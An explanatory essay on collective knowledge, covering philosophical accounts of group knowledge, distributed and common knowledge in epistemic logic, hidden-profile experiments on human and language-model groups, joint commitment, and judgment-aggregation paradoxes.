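# Collective knowledge that no individual member of a group possesses

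## What it means to say that a group knows something

Group knowledge is the knowledge that people attribute to a body such as a jury, a firm, a research team or a ship's crew. The main dispute in collective epistemology, the branch of the theory of knowledge that studies it, is whether group knowledge reduces to what individual members know. When a newspaper reports that a government knew of a danger, for example, this may be shorthand for what certain ministers and officials knew, or the government may have known something that nobody in it knew.

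One common example comes from *Cognition in the Wild*, in which the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins (1995) describes how a team on the bridge navigates a US Navy helicopter carrier, which he gives the pseudonym USS Palau. Near land, up to ten people fix the ship's position together, each doing a small part of the job, and the ship gets safely into port. Some philosophers conclude that the crew knows where the ship is although no single sailor does.

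The other case is a hypothetical one that Hiller and Randall (2022), in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, take from Jennifer Lackey, a philosopher who writes on group belief. The 47 members of a UN Population Commission separately collect data and enter it into a computer. The computer calculates that the birth rate of Latinos in the United States is rising and sends this conclusion to the New York Times, which prints it as the commission's finding. No member is aware of the conclusion. Hiller and Randall think the commission still knows that the birth rate is rising, but Lackey disagrees.

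Kallestrup, in *Who Knows?*, distinguishes saying that a group knows something from saying that a flower knows when to blossom. People praise groups for getting things right and hold them to account for getting things wrong, but they do neither with flowers, so talk of group knowledge may be more than a figure of speech. Blame in particular seems to require a group that believes and knows things. *When do groups know*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, gives the example of the oil company BP. Accusing BP of lying about the safety of the dispersants it used on the Gulf of Mexico spill implies that BP believed they were unsafe.

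### What it takes for one person to know

Knowledge here means knowing that something is the case, such as that tigers have stripes (the example in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science), rather than knowing how to do something, such as ride a bicycle. On the traditional definition, a person knows a proposition if it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. *Epistemic Issues and Group Knowledge* (Boddy, 2014) traces this definition back to Plato.

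To believe something is to take it to be true. Someone who believes that a shop shuts at six will hurry at ten to six, and she still has the belief when she is asleep or thinking about something else. Having such a standing belief differs from being ready to form one. Most people have never multiplied 17 by 23, so they do not yet believe that the answer is 391, though they would as soon as they did the sum. Kallestrup (2022), in *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited*, relies heavily on this distinction, because much of what people call group knowledge is stored in files that somebody could consult but nobody has.

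Justification separates knowing from guessing right. Two people believe it will rain tomorrow, one because she has read the forecast and the other because his knee aches. If it rains, both had a true belief, but only she had good grounds for it. Philosophers disagree about whether good grounds depend on the person's evidence, the belief's fit with her other beliefs, or the reliability of the process that produced it.

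A true belief held on good grounds can still fall short of knowledge. Suppose a man looks at a station clock that reads ten past four, and the time is ten past four, but the clock stopped yesterday. He had every reason to trust the clock, yet most people would deny that he knows the time, because he was right by luck. Edmund Gettier published the first famous cases of this kind in 1963, and philosophers have been adding conditions to the definition of knowledge ever since. In *Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge*, Pritchard (2022) proposes that a true belief is knowledge when the person's own cognitive ability explains, in significant part, why she got it right. This excludes beliefs produced by a brain lesion, even if they happen to be reliably true, but it allows someone to learn from an expert as long as she uses some judgement about whom to trust. On the view Boddy calls fallibilism,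 knowledge does not require certainty either. People know what they are wearing without ruling out every imagined scenario in which they are mistaken.

A person can also lose knowledge without forgetting anything. A defeater is a belief or piece of evidence that removes the justification for another belief. Carter's *Group Knowledge and Epistemic Defeat* sorts defeaters in two ways. For example, a traveller believes that her train leaves at 9.10 because the timetable in her bag gives that time.

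- A friend texts that the 9.10 is not running, and she believes him. This is a *rebutting* defeater: it counts against the truth of her belief.
- She notices that the timetable is last year's. This is an *undercutting* defeater. The train may well leave at 9.10, but she no longer has a good reason to think so.

Both are *psychological* defeaters, because they depend on something she believes. A *normative* defeater is something she ought to believe, given the evidence available to her, but does not. She would have one if the station board showed the cancellation and she walked past without looking up. Defeaters can themselves be defeated. If the friend texts again to say he meant Sunday's train, her original grounds are as good as before.

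Carter infers from this that if ordinary defeaters can destroy a person's knowledge, they must be able to destroy a group's knowledge too, and that a theory of group knowledge must explain how. Several of the most promising theories have difficulty doing so.

### Summative and non-summative accounts

On a summative account, a group knows something only if all or enough of its members know it. Kallestrup quotes an early version by Anthony Quinton, who held in 1975 that ascribing a mental state to a group is an indirect way of ascribing it to its members. On his view, if the industrial working class is determined to resist a law, then all or most industrial workers are.

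The summative account, on which a group knows something when all or most of its members know it, needs two changes. A government may know something because three ministers know it, even if thousands of civil servants have never heard of it. Kallestrup, who eventually rejects the summative account but first tries to build a good version, therefore counts only *operative members*, whose role gives them a say in what the group believes or does. Now suppose that every operative member knows that a project has failed, but each keeps quiet for fear of ridicule. None has any reason to think that the others know, so none has a reason to do his part in a joint response, and it seems odd to say that the group knows. Kallestrup therefore adds that the operative members must know of each other's knowledge. With these changes, the summative account is a serious position that fits most everyday talk of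 what firms and ministries know.

On a non-summative account, a group can know something that none of its members knows. One good case is enough to show this, and Kallestrup thinks a criminal jury supplies it. A man on trial for careless driving is guilty, and the police report, camera footage and eyewitnesses establish his guilt beyond reasonable doubt. But every juror has also heard, from a usually reliable source who is wrong this time, that the man was at home. The judge tells the jurors to ignore hearsay. Each juror still believes that the man is guilty, but the hearsay is a rebutting defeater, so none of them knows it. Kallestrup argues that the jury as a body does know it, because it has put the hearsay aside and so has no defeater. In *Who Knows?* he describes the reverse case, in which hearsay gives every juror knowledge of the man's guilt, but the jury lacks that knowledge because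 it may not use the hearsay.

Lackey objects that courts exclude hearsay because the other side cannot cross-examine its source, which is a matter of fair procedure and has no bearing on how strongly the hearsay supports a conclusion. Kallestrup replies that a criminal court cannot operate outside its legal charter, so it can be rational only by following that charter. This explains why the jury is right to convict, but it does less to explain why a correct verdict should count as knowledge when the jurors reached it by setting aside evidence they themselves find weighty.

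### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Non-summative accounts differ a great deal in how much they ask anyone to accept. There are three claims to keep apart:

1. A group can know something that no member knows.
2. A group can know something of which no member is even aware.
3. What a group knows does not depend on its members' minds alone.

Carter calls the first of these the moderate claim and the second the radical claim. The jury example, if it works, supports only the moderate claim, since every juror has considered whether the defendant is guilty and believes so. The population commission example is a case for the radical claim. Carter reads "not aware" as "completely oblivious", because the two claims would be the same if being aware of a fact meant knowing it. The best-known defender of the radical claim is the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that science can know a published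 result that everyone alive has forgotten.

The third claim is that what a group knows can change without any change in its members' minds. Philosophers call this a failure of supervenience on members' minds. For example, two clubs might have members whose thoughts and memories match exactly. The first club has an old ledger recording a debt that everybody has forgotten, while that page is blank in the second club's ledger. If the first club knows about the debt and the second does not, supervenience fails, because the only difference between them is what the ledgers record.

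Carter notes that the radical claim does not imply this denial. Suppose one colleague knows that Ann is taller than Ben, another knows that Ben is taller than Carl, and neither has ever thought about Ann and Carl together. Someone might say that the two colleagues together know that Ann is taller than Carl. Neither would be aware of this knowledge, yet it could be determined entirely by what is in their individual minds.

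Philosophers also differ in how they deny that a group's knowledge supervenes on its members' minds. Kallestrup thinks it depends on the members' minds, what they do and how their roles connect them, but not on libraries or websites. Hiller and Randall also include devices that store or process information, even the group's notebook. Someone could agree with Kallestrup and still deny that the club with the ledger knows about the debt.

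The navigation of the ship Palau is the standard example for the moderate claim, but it is a weaker example than its reputation suggests. Keller and Bazerman (1996) describe the navigation routine in *Review Symposium*, a set of reviews of Hutchins's book. About every three minutes, two operators on opposite sides of the ship take compass bearings on three landmarks. They report the bearings over the intercom to a recorder, who writes them in the log and repeats them aloud. A plotter draws them on the chart with a protractor-like tool, and the ship's position is inside the triangle formed by the three lines. Meanwhile, someone else measures the depth of the water, and a navigator and an assistant supervise, interpret the charts and logs, and give orders to the helmsman.

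Nobody on the bridge is aware of the whole process, but the plotter and the navigator can both see its result, a mark on a chart. They rely on the operators' word for the bearings, but people know many things on someone else's word. The senior people don't trust blindly, either. According to a report that Hutchins co-wrote, novices start with the simplest jobs, such as taking readings, and move up along the same path that the information follows, so the seniors have done the junior work themselves.

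The Palau case shows that a team can find out what none of its members could have found out alone at that speed. It is much less clear that the team ends up knowing something that nobody on board knows. Hutchins claims in his introduction that groups have cognitive properties that no one could predict from the properties of their members. Carter credits him with the further view that a crew can know what no sailor knows, which requires an additional argument.

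Pritchard thinks that claims of group knowledge usually lack a supporting argument. A scientist who relies on a colleague's calibration readings gains knowledge of her own with someone else's help. He would still credit the knowledge to individuals when two colleagues have worked together so closely and for so long that each one's thinking has become part of the other's. We need to say that the group itself knows something only if neither description fits, and such a group would also have to hold beliefs, which is a large assumption. Pritchard leaves open whether such cases exist, but he puts the burden of proof on those who say they do. The population commission, at least, cannot be explained in either way, since no individual in it believes the conclusion.

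### Crowds, committees and clubs

This makes sense only for some sets of people. The twelve Swedish students in Kallestrup's department share a feature but do nothing together. The British electorate continues to exist as its members change every day, but Kallestrup still does not count it as a group. An organised group, as he uses the term, has roles that relate its members to one another, shared aims, rules for pursuing those aims, and members who intend to act jointly. A university committee meets these conditions, unlike the inhabitants of Edinburgh.

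A summative account is enough for a mere collection of people. To say that the electorate knows who the prime minister is means that most voters know it. The proportion who know plays no part in anything the electorate does as a body, because the electorate has no way to use knowledge.

An organised group can act on what its members know, and this affects what the group itself knows. Kallestrup imagines seven students who are the only members of both the Library Committee and the Squash Club. All seven know that the library is short of textbooks. The committee knows this too and can ask the university to buy more. It would be strange to say that the Squash Club knows it, since the fact is of no use for anything the club exists to do. If that is right, two groups with the same members can know different things, and counting how many members know a fact must give the wrong answer for one of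 the groups.

The summative account can avoid this problem if it is also restricted to what operative members know in their capacity as members. For example, an epidemiologist who advises the government on infection rates may also keep her tennis club's accounts. What she knows about the club's money does not count as something the government's advisers know as a group.

Organisation matters even more to a non-summative account. If no member knows the proposition, something else must explain how the group acquired it and can act on it, and the obvious candidate is the way the members' work fits together. Boddy similarly says that a group must have ties connected with knowledge before it can behave like a knower. Kallestrup and Bird disagree about how tight those ties must be. Kallestrup requires shared aims and joint intentions, so he denies that the scientific community as a whole is a group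 that can know things. Bird thinks it is enough that scientists depend on one another's work.

A group might come to know something that no member knows by pooling scattered information, adopting a view together, storing results where others can find them, or dividing a question into parts. The last of these happens in HCH, an imagined tree of copies of one person who each work briefly on a small piece of a problem. If such a process produces a true answer that nobody has in mind, it remains to be settled whether that answer counts as knowledge.

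## Distributed knowledge in logic, or what members would know by pooling

If each member of a group holds a piece of information, we might say that the group knows whatever follows from all the pieces together. Epistemic logic, the branch of logic that studies knowledge, has an exact version of this idea called distributed knowledge.

### Two witnesses and four suspects

Suppose the police have four suspects for a burglary: one tall and left-handed, one tall and right-handed, one short and left-handed, and one short and right-handed. Ann saw the burglar and knows that he is tall. Bob examined the forced window and knows that the burglar is left-handed. Neither can name the culprit, but only one suspect is both tall and left-handed, so together they have enough information to identify him.

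Logicians describe such a case with *possible worlds*, which are the different ways things might be. Here there are four, one for each suspect's guilt. Each person has an *accessibility relation*, which links any two worlds that the person cannot tell apart. Ann can tell the culprit's height but not which hand he uses, so her relation links the two worlds with a tall culprit to each other, and the two with a short culprit to each other. Bob's relation links the two worlds with a left-handed culprit and, separately, the two with a right-handed one. Every relation also links each world to itself, so nobody ever rules out the real world, and therefore nobody in this logic can know something false.

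A person knows whatever is true in all the worlds that she leaves open. For a statement p and a member i of a group G:

- K_i p ("i knows that p") holds in a world w if p is true in every world that i's relation links to w.
- D_G p ("p is distributed knowledge in G") holds in w if p is true in every world that *all* the members' relations link to w.

D_G uses the intersection of the members' relations, R_G = R_1 ∩ R_2 ∩ … ∩ R_m, so the group can rule out any world that at least one member can rule out. Ann leaves open the two tall suspects and Bob leaves open the two left-handed ones. The only suspect in both sets is the tall left-handed one, so his guilt is distributed knowledge.

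Anything that one member knows is distributed knowledge, so K_i p implies D_G p. The worlds that the group leaves open are always among those that member i leaves open, so if p is true in all of member i's worlds, it is true in all of the group's. The converse is false, because Ann and Bob have distributed knowledge of who the culprit is, but neither of them knows who it is.

A group also never loses distributed knowledge by gaining a member, because another relation can only remove worlds from the intersection. Real groups can lose knowledge when someone joins. A new juror who repeats a convincing but false alibi may give the others a defeater that destroys their knowledge of the defendant's guilt. This cannot happen in the logic, which pools only what members know, and everything they know is true. Members with identical information also gain nothing by pooling it, which will matter for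 the identical copies in HCH.

Distributed knowledge is non-summative only in a fairly limited sense. A group can have distributed knowledge of something no member has ever thought of, but that knowledge depends only on what each member can rule out. It doesn't change unless some member's information changes, so the forgotten ledger in the club's cupboard adds nothing to it.

### From distributed to common knowledge

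The notion comes from computer science. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, wanted a way to reason about networks in which each processor acts only on its own data and the messages it receives. Their paper first appeared in 1984. In an earlier version they used the name "implicit knowledge", which they dropped because other authors were using it for something else. They explain distributed knowledge as what someone would know who knew everything that each member knows, and they put it at the bottom of a scale:

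- *Distributed knowledge*, D_G p.
- *Someone knows*, S_G p: at least one member knows p.
- *Everyone knows*, E_G p: each member knows p.
- *Common knowledge*, C_G p: everyone knows p, everyone knows that everyone knows p, and so on without end.

Common knowledge implies that everyone knows, which implies that someone knows, which implies distributed knowledge. The levels can also coincide. If all the processors read from the same memory and know only what is in it, whatever one of them knows is common knowledge.

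Halpern and Moses use a puzzle about muddy children to show why the top of the scale matters. Two children in a group, Clara and Dan, have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see every forehead except their own. They all see some mud, so they all know that at least one child is muddy. But Clara does not know whether she is muddy. If she is clean, Dan sees only clean foreheads, so she does not know that Dan knows at least one child is muddy.

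Their father now announces that at least one of them is muddy, and repeatedly asks whether anyone can prove that they have mud on their head. The first time, all the children answer no. Clara reasons that if her forehead were clean, Dan would have seen no mud and would have answered yes, so she must be muddy. Dan reasons the same way, and both answer yes the second time. With three muddy children it takes three questions, and so on. The father has told the children nothing they did not already know, but without his announcement they would keep answering no forever. Telling each child privately would not have helped, because they need to know what the others know.

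Kallestrup's improved summative account also requires the operative members to know of each other's knowledge, which is roughly the second step of common knowledge. Halpern and Moses prove that a group cannot attain full common knowledge when its messages might fail to arrive, and *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) proposes a revised notion for changing situations in which the traditional kind does not arise.

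Distributed knowledge, at the bottom of the scale, matters more for the question of what groups know. Halpern and Moses use the term *fact discovery* for the step from distributed knowledge to someone's knowing. Their example is deadlock, in which several processes on a network are stuck because each is waiting for another. The evidence of this is spread across the machines, so the system has distributed knowledge of the deadlock from the start. No machine can act on it until an algorithm has gathered the information in one place. If a group must be able to act on a fact in order to know it, as Kallestrup's example of the Squash Club suggests, distributed knowledge alone is not enough for group knowledge.

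### Two definitions that come apart

In *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (2024), Galimullin and Kuijer compare the definitions in use and describe distributed knowledge as hypothetical. A group has distributed knowledge of a proposition p if its members could learn p by combining what they know, even if they never talk to each other. Logicians disagree about what "combining" means.

On the more common *intersection* definition, given above, p is distributed knowledge if it is true in every world that no member can rule out. On the *full communication* definition, p is distributed knowledge if it follows logically from all the sentences that at least one member knows. These definitions can give different results, though logicians often assumed they were equivalent. In *Group Knowledge Isn't Always Distributed (Neither Is It Always Implicit)*, van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer built a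 model with six worlds in which they differ. Its two agents know exactly the same sentences, so neither has anything to tell the other, but by the intersection definition they still have distributed knowledge of something that neither knows.

*Bisimulation and Distributed Knowledge Revisited* (Roelofsen, 2005) illustrates the same point with a smaller model of four worlds, which we can picture with two coins. Ann sees one coin and Bob sees the other. Both coins show heads. Let p be the statement that the coins show the same side.

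Ann cannot tell heads–heads from heads–tails, and Bob cannot tell heads–heads from tails–heads. Heads–heads is the only possibility they share, and the coins match there, so D_G p holds.

Now suppose that Ann and Bob share a very limited language. It has the sentence "the coins match" and the expressions "not", "and", "Ann knows that" and "Bob knows that", but no words for heads and tails. Swapping heads and tails everywhere would change nothing the language can describe, so the same sentences are true when both coins show heads as when both show tails, and likewise for the two worlds in which the coins differ. Any sentence Ann knows must be true in a world where the coins match and in one where they differ, so it is true in all four worlds. The same goes for Bob. Each can truthfully say "I don't know whether the coins match", but the other already knew that. Nothing they can tell each other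 implies p, so p is not distributed knowledge by the full communication definition.

Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that the definitions agree if there are finitely many worlds and, for any two of them, some sentence is true in one and false in the other. Each member can then describe the worlds she has ruled out, and the others can rule them out too. Both conditions are necessary. The example of the four suspects meets them, and the coin example would too if the language had a word for heads.

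Roelofsen concludes that the right definition depends on how the members communicate. Full communication is correct if they can use only the language in which the logician describes them, and intersection is correct if they have some richer way to convey what they can rule out. That seems right, and it favours intersection for most committees and research teams, since people who lack a word can invent one, point or show a photograph. Van der Hoek and his co-authors raise the opposite worry, that group knowledge may be of no use if the members cannot turn it into knowledge that one of them has.

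Galimullin and Kuijer define twelve versions of distributed knowledge without trying to settle on one. The versions differ in whether members share sentences or use some wordless means, whether each contributes one sentence or infinitely many, whether they speak at once or in turn, and whether everyone has to learn p or only one of them. Galimullin and Kuijer prove that only five of the twelve differ from one another, and that these five can be ranked from most to least demanding. Intersection is the least demanding, so anything that is distributed knowledge in one of the other senses is also distributed knowledge by intersection. The most demanding version, in which each member contributes a single sentence, is equivalent to full communication.

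One surprising equivalence is that when each member gets one sentence, speaking in turn does not help and the order never matters, even though later speakers can build on what they have heard. Suppose Ann knows p and Bob knows that p implies q. If Ann speaks first, Bob can announce q. But he could equally have said "if p, then q" at the outset, and Ann could have worked out q.

The number of sentences does matter in infinite cases. Imagine that Ann and Bob each have an endless list of yes-or-no answers, and both know that a treasure exists if and only if the lists agree at every point. If the lists do agree, Ann and Bob can find out that the treasure exists by reading them out in full. No single sentence from each of them would be enough, because a sentence can mention only finitely many entries. None of this affects a case like the four suspects, where all the versions agree.

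### Facts that pooling makes false

Distributed knowledge concerns what was true before the members shared their information, which matters for statements about what somebody does not know. For example, Ann and Bob have distributed knowledge of the true statement "the culprit is tall, and Bob does not know that the culprit is tall". Bob could never know this himself, because he would have to know that the culprit is tall, and then the second half would be false. When Ann tells him what she saw, the statement stops being true, and he learns that it used to be true.

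So a group can have distributed knowledge of something that can never become knowledge shared by all its members. Galimullin and Kuijer follow earlier definitions, which ask only whether members could discover that the statement had been true. Other logicians have studied what a group knows after its members have talked, which does not include such statements.

### Why pooling costs no thought

In this logic, every agent knows all the logical consequences of what they know. This follows from two standard rules. Every agent knows every provable statement, and an agent who knows both p and "if p, then q" also knows q. Philosophers call this idealisation *logical omniscience*. In the usual possible-worlds picture, even someone who has never multiplied 17 by 23 knows that the answer is 391, because it is 391 in every possible world.

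The same rules apply to D_G, so a group has distributed knowledge of everything that follows from its members' combined information. Van der Hoek and colleagues illustrate this with three computer scientists who are trying to prove P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. One scientist has proved a first lemma, another has proved a second, and a third has proved that the two lemmas together imply the conjecture. If they met, they could put the proof together. In the logic, they have distributed knowledge of the theorem even before they meet, though in practice someone would still have to notice that the three results fit together. Taken literally, the example has a problem, because a mathematical truth holds in every possible world, so each scientist would have known the theorem before proving anything. To avoid this, the logician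 has to treat the lemmas as if they might have been false.

Economists make the same idealisation when they assume that people draw all the consequences of their information at once. Akerlof, Holden and Li (2026) drop this assumption in *Getting the Picture* and give people a limited working memory. In their example, a man choosing between two suits cares equally about quality and fit. He scores the first suit 10 for quality and 3 for fit, and the second 2 and 8. If he can hold four numbers in mind, he sees immediately that the first suit is better. If he can hold two, he works out that the first is ahead by 8 on quality and stores that result, then works out that it is behind by 5 on fit, stores that, and compares the two. If he can hold only one, he never reaches an answer, although he has all the information from the start.

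Now suppose that four friends each know one of the scores. As a group, they have distributed knowledge that the first suit is better. But if they read their numbers out to a man who can think about only one at a time, nobody knows which suit to buy even after all four scores have been read.

In the 1990s, Halpern, Moses and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi proposed a fix called *algorithmic knowledge*. They give each agent an algorithm that takes a statement and the agent's data and returns "yes", "no" or "don't know". The agent knows the statement, in the algorithmic sense, only if the answer is "yes", so an agent with a weak algorithm knows less than its data imply. An algorithm might return "yes" to a false statement, so they also define a *sound* algorithm, which returns "yes" only when the agent knows the statement in the ordinary sense of the logic.

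This drops the assumption that reasoning takes no effort, but it still credits people with answers they have not worked out. Someone with a good method for multiplication algorithmically knows the product of 17 and 23 before she calculates it, because the method would return the right answer. Kallestrup would say that she is only ready to form the belief.

When we apply the repair to a group, we must also say what does the reasoning. If Ann and Bob both report to a detective, he can combine their statements, but then an individual knows who did it. If they never meet and nobody collects what they know, no algorithm runs on their joint information. The UN commission comes closer to meeting this requirement than the two witnesses do, because its computer combines the members' data, even though no member has read the result.

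### Groups that have the facts and miss the answer

The logic leaves out the work of pooling the information and drawing the conclusion. Experiments can measure how much each matters. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the standard design, the *hidden profile*, in 1985. The experimenter gives some facts to every member of a group and each of the remaining facts to only one member. The shared facts point to a wrong option, but the unshared facts, put together, show that a different option is better. Members do not know in advance which of their facts the others lack.

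A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, cited by Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) in *Consilience*, found that human groups talked much more about facts all their members knew than about facts only some knew. Groups whose members had different facts were also less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, ran the same kind of test on groups of language models and, for comparison, on people. In one task, four members have to choose where to evacuate to. West City has hotels with supplies and lies across a bridge. East Town has shelter and volunteers and lies beyond a tunnel. North Hill has only a school without much privacy, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to it, though there is also a driveway. All four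 members know this much. Each then has one further fact:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the truck.

The river and the dam rule out the bridge, and the truck and the fire rule out the tunnel, which leaves North Hill. This resembles the four suspects, except that eliminating each wrong option takes facts from two people. Other hidden-profile tasks fit the logic less closely, because the combined facts make one option better without ruling out the rest.

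Li and colleagues first tried three such tasks on people and on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They then built HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 tasks, and ran 15 models on it, with ten sessions per task. The table gives the share of correct choices.

| Group | Facts split, before discussion | Facts split, after discussion | Everyone has all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 3 tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
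| GPT-4.1, 3 tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| 15 language models, 65 tasks | 8–22% | 30.1% | 80.7% |

The combined information and the distributed knowledge are the same in all three columns, but how often the members reach the answer changes. Splitting the facts lowered people's accuracy, and discussion recovered a little over half of that loss, compared with less than a third for GPT-4.1. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro scored highest of the 15 models after discussion, at 67%, which was still 31 percentage points below its score with all the facts. Models that reasoned better on their own did not reliably do better in groups.

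Longer discussion did not solve the problem. On the three original tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 23% after 15 rounds but only 13% after 20. Telling the agents that their information might differ raised the score to 37%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 47%. Larger groups tended to gain less from discussion, which added 35 percentage points with three agents and less than one with seven. But the trend was uneven, and the figures for groups of five or more come from only five tasks each.

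To find out whether the agents were failing to share facts or failing to reason from them, Li and colleagues made every agent disclose all its facts in the first round. On a set of 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 4% to 93% and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17% to 98%. The agents could draw the conclusion once they had the facts, but they did not share them unprompted. A milder rule raised the scores to 80% for GPT-4.1 and 73% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. It required each agent to give one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, and then to sum up the evidence before voting.

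The benchmark doesn't show that reasoning is never the problem, because the reasoning in most of its tasks is easy. GPT-4.1 itself generated 57 of the 65 tasks, and the researchers deliberately kept only those that it solved at least 80% of the time with all the facts, in order to isolate failures of communication.

Babu and colleagues tested 12 models, including two versions of DeepSeek V4 from 2026, and still found the gap. With fixed turn-taking, DeepSeek-v4-Pro chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 95% when every agent had all the facts. They then added a controller that monitors the discussion and chooses the next step. It can have an agent challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or bring up a new fact. A separate rule picks which agent speaks, often the one that has said least. The controller never answers the question or supplies evidence itself.

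The average score rose from 26% to 83% under the best controller, which follows simple fixed rules. The models averaged 70% when they had all the facts and no discussion. This comparison somewhat favors the controller, because its groups had several rounds to think, while the fully informed agents just voted. The scores may also come from different sets of tasks. The benchmark has 65 tasks, but every score reported for the controllers is a multiple of 1/45, within rounding, and Babu and his co-authors took the other figures from an earlier baseline.

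They also generated a second set of problems, about planning trips for several people, that required harder reasoning. Agents that each had all the group's facts but did not discuss them were right only 37% of the time. Agents that each had some of the facts and took turns talking were right 50% of the time, and the best controller raised this to 67%.

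## Groups that adopt a view none of their members holds

Groups in hidden-profile experiments go wrong when nobody draws the conclusion that their combined facts support. When a group settles its position by agreement or by a vote, it may also adopt a view that none of its members holds. Gilbert (1987), in *Modelling collective belief*, proposed the best-known account of how agreement can produce such a view, which she then called the "joint acceptance" model.

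### Joint commitment

In *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*, Gilbert and Pilchman give a later version, in which a group believes a proposition exactly when its members have jointly committed to believe it "as a body".

When Jake decides to go to the store, he commits himself, and he can cancel the commitment by changing his mind. People make a joint commitment together, and none of them can cancel it alone. To create it, each must openly express readiness to commit them all, so that their readiness is common knowledge. To believe p "as a body" is to act together as a single believer of p would. A member speaking as a member must not flatly deny p, though she may say "Personally, I doubt it". Some collective beliefs also affect how members should act. If a group of friends collectively believe that smoking is bad, each of them is under some pressure not to smoke, whereas a collective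 belief in the big bang will hardly affect how they act.

In one of Gilbert's examples, Joe meets Karen and says "Lovely day!" because he wants to say something pleasant. Karen wants to be agreeable and answers, "Yes, indeed!" They run into Fred, who grumbles about the weather, and Karen tells him, "We think it's a lovely day!" She seems to be right about what she and Joe think as a pair, whatever either of them privately thinks.

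If Joe then tells Fred the weather is miserable, Karen could fairly complain that he has just agreed it was lovely. According to Gilbert, Joe owed it to Karen not to contradict their shared view, so she has the standing to rebuke him even if she chooses not to. This is Gilbert's main evidence against summative accounts, because if Joe and Karen had merely happened to like the weather, Joe could have changed his mind without owing Karen anything.

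If Gilbert is right about group belief, a group can believe something that none of its members personally believes. Members may go along with a view because they want the discussion to end or hope to please someone powerful. They may come to believe it later, but they need not.

Members may not even know what they collectively believe. If they have jointly committed themselves to whatever their leader says on a subject, her announcement commits them all, including those who have not heard it yet, though the leader herself knows what she said.

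Gilbert thinks that scientific communities have collective beliefs too. Rolin explains in *Science as collective knowledge* that, on Gilbert's view, a scientist who takes part in such a belief may not deny it without qualification, and her colleagues can rebuke her if she does. In *Collective Belief, Kuhn, and the String Theory Community*, Weatherall and Gilbert (2015) argue that these obligations can keep scientists from producing new ideas and from judging them fairly. They suggest that this helps to explain what Thomas Kuhn called normal science, in which researchers work within a framework without questioning it. Their main example is the community of string theorists, whose habits fellow physicist Lee Smolin criticised in a 2006 book.

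Others doubt that joint commitment matters this much in science. Rolin reports that the philosopher K. Brad Wray thinks only research teams, not whole fields, can have collective knowledge, though she disagrees with him. Wray (2024) argues that scientific groups should revise their beliefs mainly according to the weight of the evidence. If Weatherall and Gilbert are right about string theory, the community's claim to knowledge is weaker, because a physicist who keeps quiet about a flaw out of loyalty to the shared view withholds from her colleagues something that could undermine the justification for it.

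### Voting on the reasons

Voting can give a group a view that differs from its members' views, even when everyone votes sincerely. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) starts from a problem legal scholars call the doctrinal paradox. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

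| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge reasons correctly from his own answers. If the court votes on the verdict, the defendant wins by two to one. If it votes on the two premises and applies the law to the results, the defendant loses, although two of the three judges think he should win. If the court adopts the majority view on both premises and the verdict, it contradicts itself.

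Judge 3 thinks the defendant is liable, so at least one member holds the group's conclusion. This is always the case with two premises. Fewer than half the judges reject each premise, so at least one judge must accept both, and therefore the conclusion. With three premises, the group can reach a conclusion that no judge holds. Suppose the law also requires the other party to have sued in time.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Sued in time? | Liable? |
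|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each of the three judges rejects a different one of the three premises needed for liability, so each premise has a two-to-one majority. A court that votes on the premises therefore holds the defendant liable against the opinion of all three judges. List and Pettit describe the same pattern among three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. A majority believes that the danger is serious, a majority that the guard would work, and a majority that they can bear the loss, but no employee believes all three.

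Voting only on conclusions does not remove the problem, because groups are expected to stay consistent with their earlier decisions. If a party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, those decisions bear on its September vote about whether to cut other spending.

### Why no voting rule avoids the problem

A cleverer rule than majority voting might seem to help. List and Pettit prove that no rule can, given a few conditions. The group has at least two members, and it must judge at least two independent propositions, P and Q, as well as "P and Q" and "not both P and Q". Each member's judgments are complete (she accepts either each proposition or its negation), consistent (she never accepts both) and deductively closed (she accepts whatever follows from what she accepts). No rule can guarantee that the group's judgments have these same properties while also meeting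 three conditions:

- *Universal domain.* The rule works for every possible combination of such individual judgments.
- *Anonymity.* It makes no difference which member holds which judgments.
- *Systematicity.* The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on what members think of that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The first table is enough to prove this for three judges. Let P be "there was a valid contract" and Q be "there was a breach". Two judges accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not both". Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, so the court must accept all three statements or reject all three. It cannot accept all three, because they contradict one another. But if it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", which implies P, a statement it has rejected.

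So a group has to give something up. List and Pettit describe four workable options:

- It can let one person decide everything, which gives up anonymity.
- It can rely on its members' views lining up from left to right, which gives up universal domain. If the number of members is odd, the majority's judgments are then exactly those of the member in the middle.
- It can accept only what a very large majority accepts and leave other questions open, which gives up completeness. With k propositions, the majority must be larger than (k − 1)/k.
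- It can settle some propositions first and derive the rest, as a court does when it votes on the premises. This gives up systematicity.

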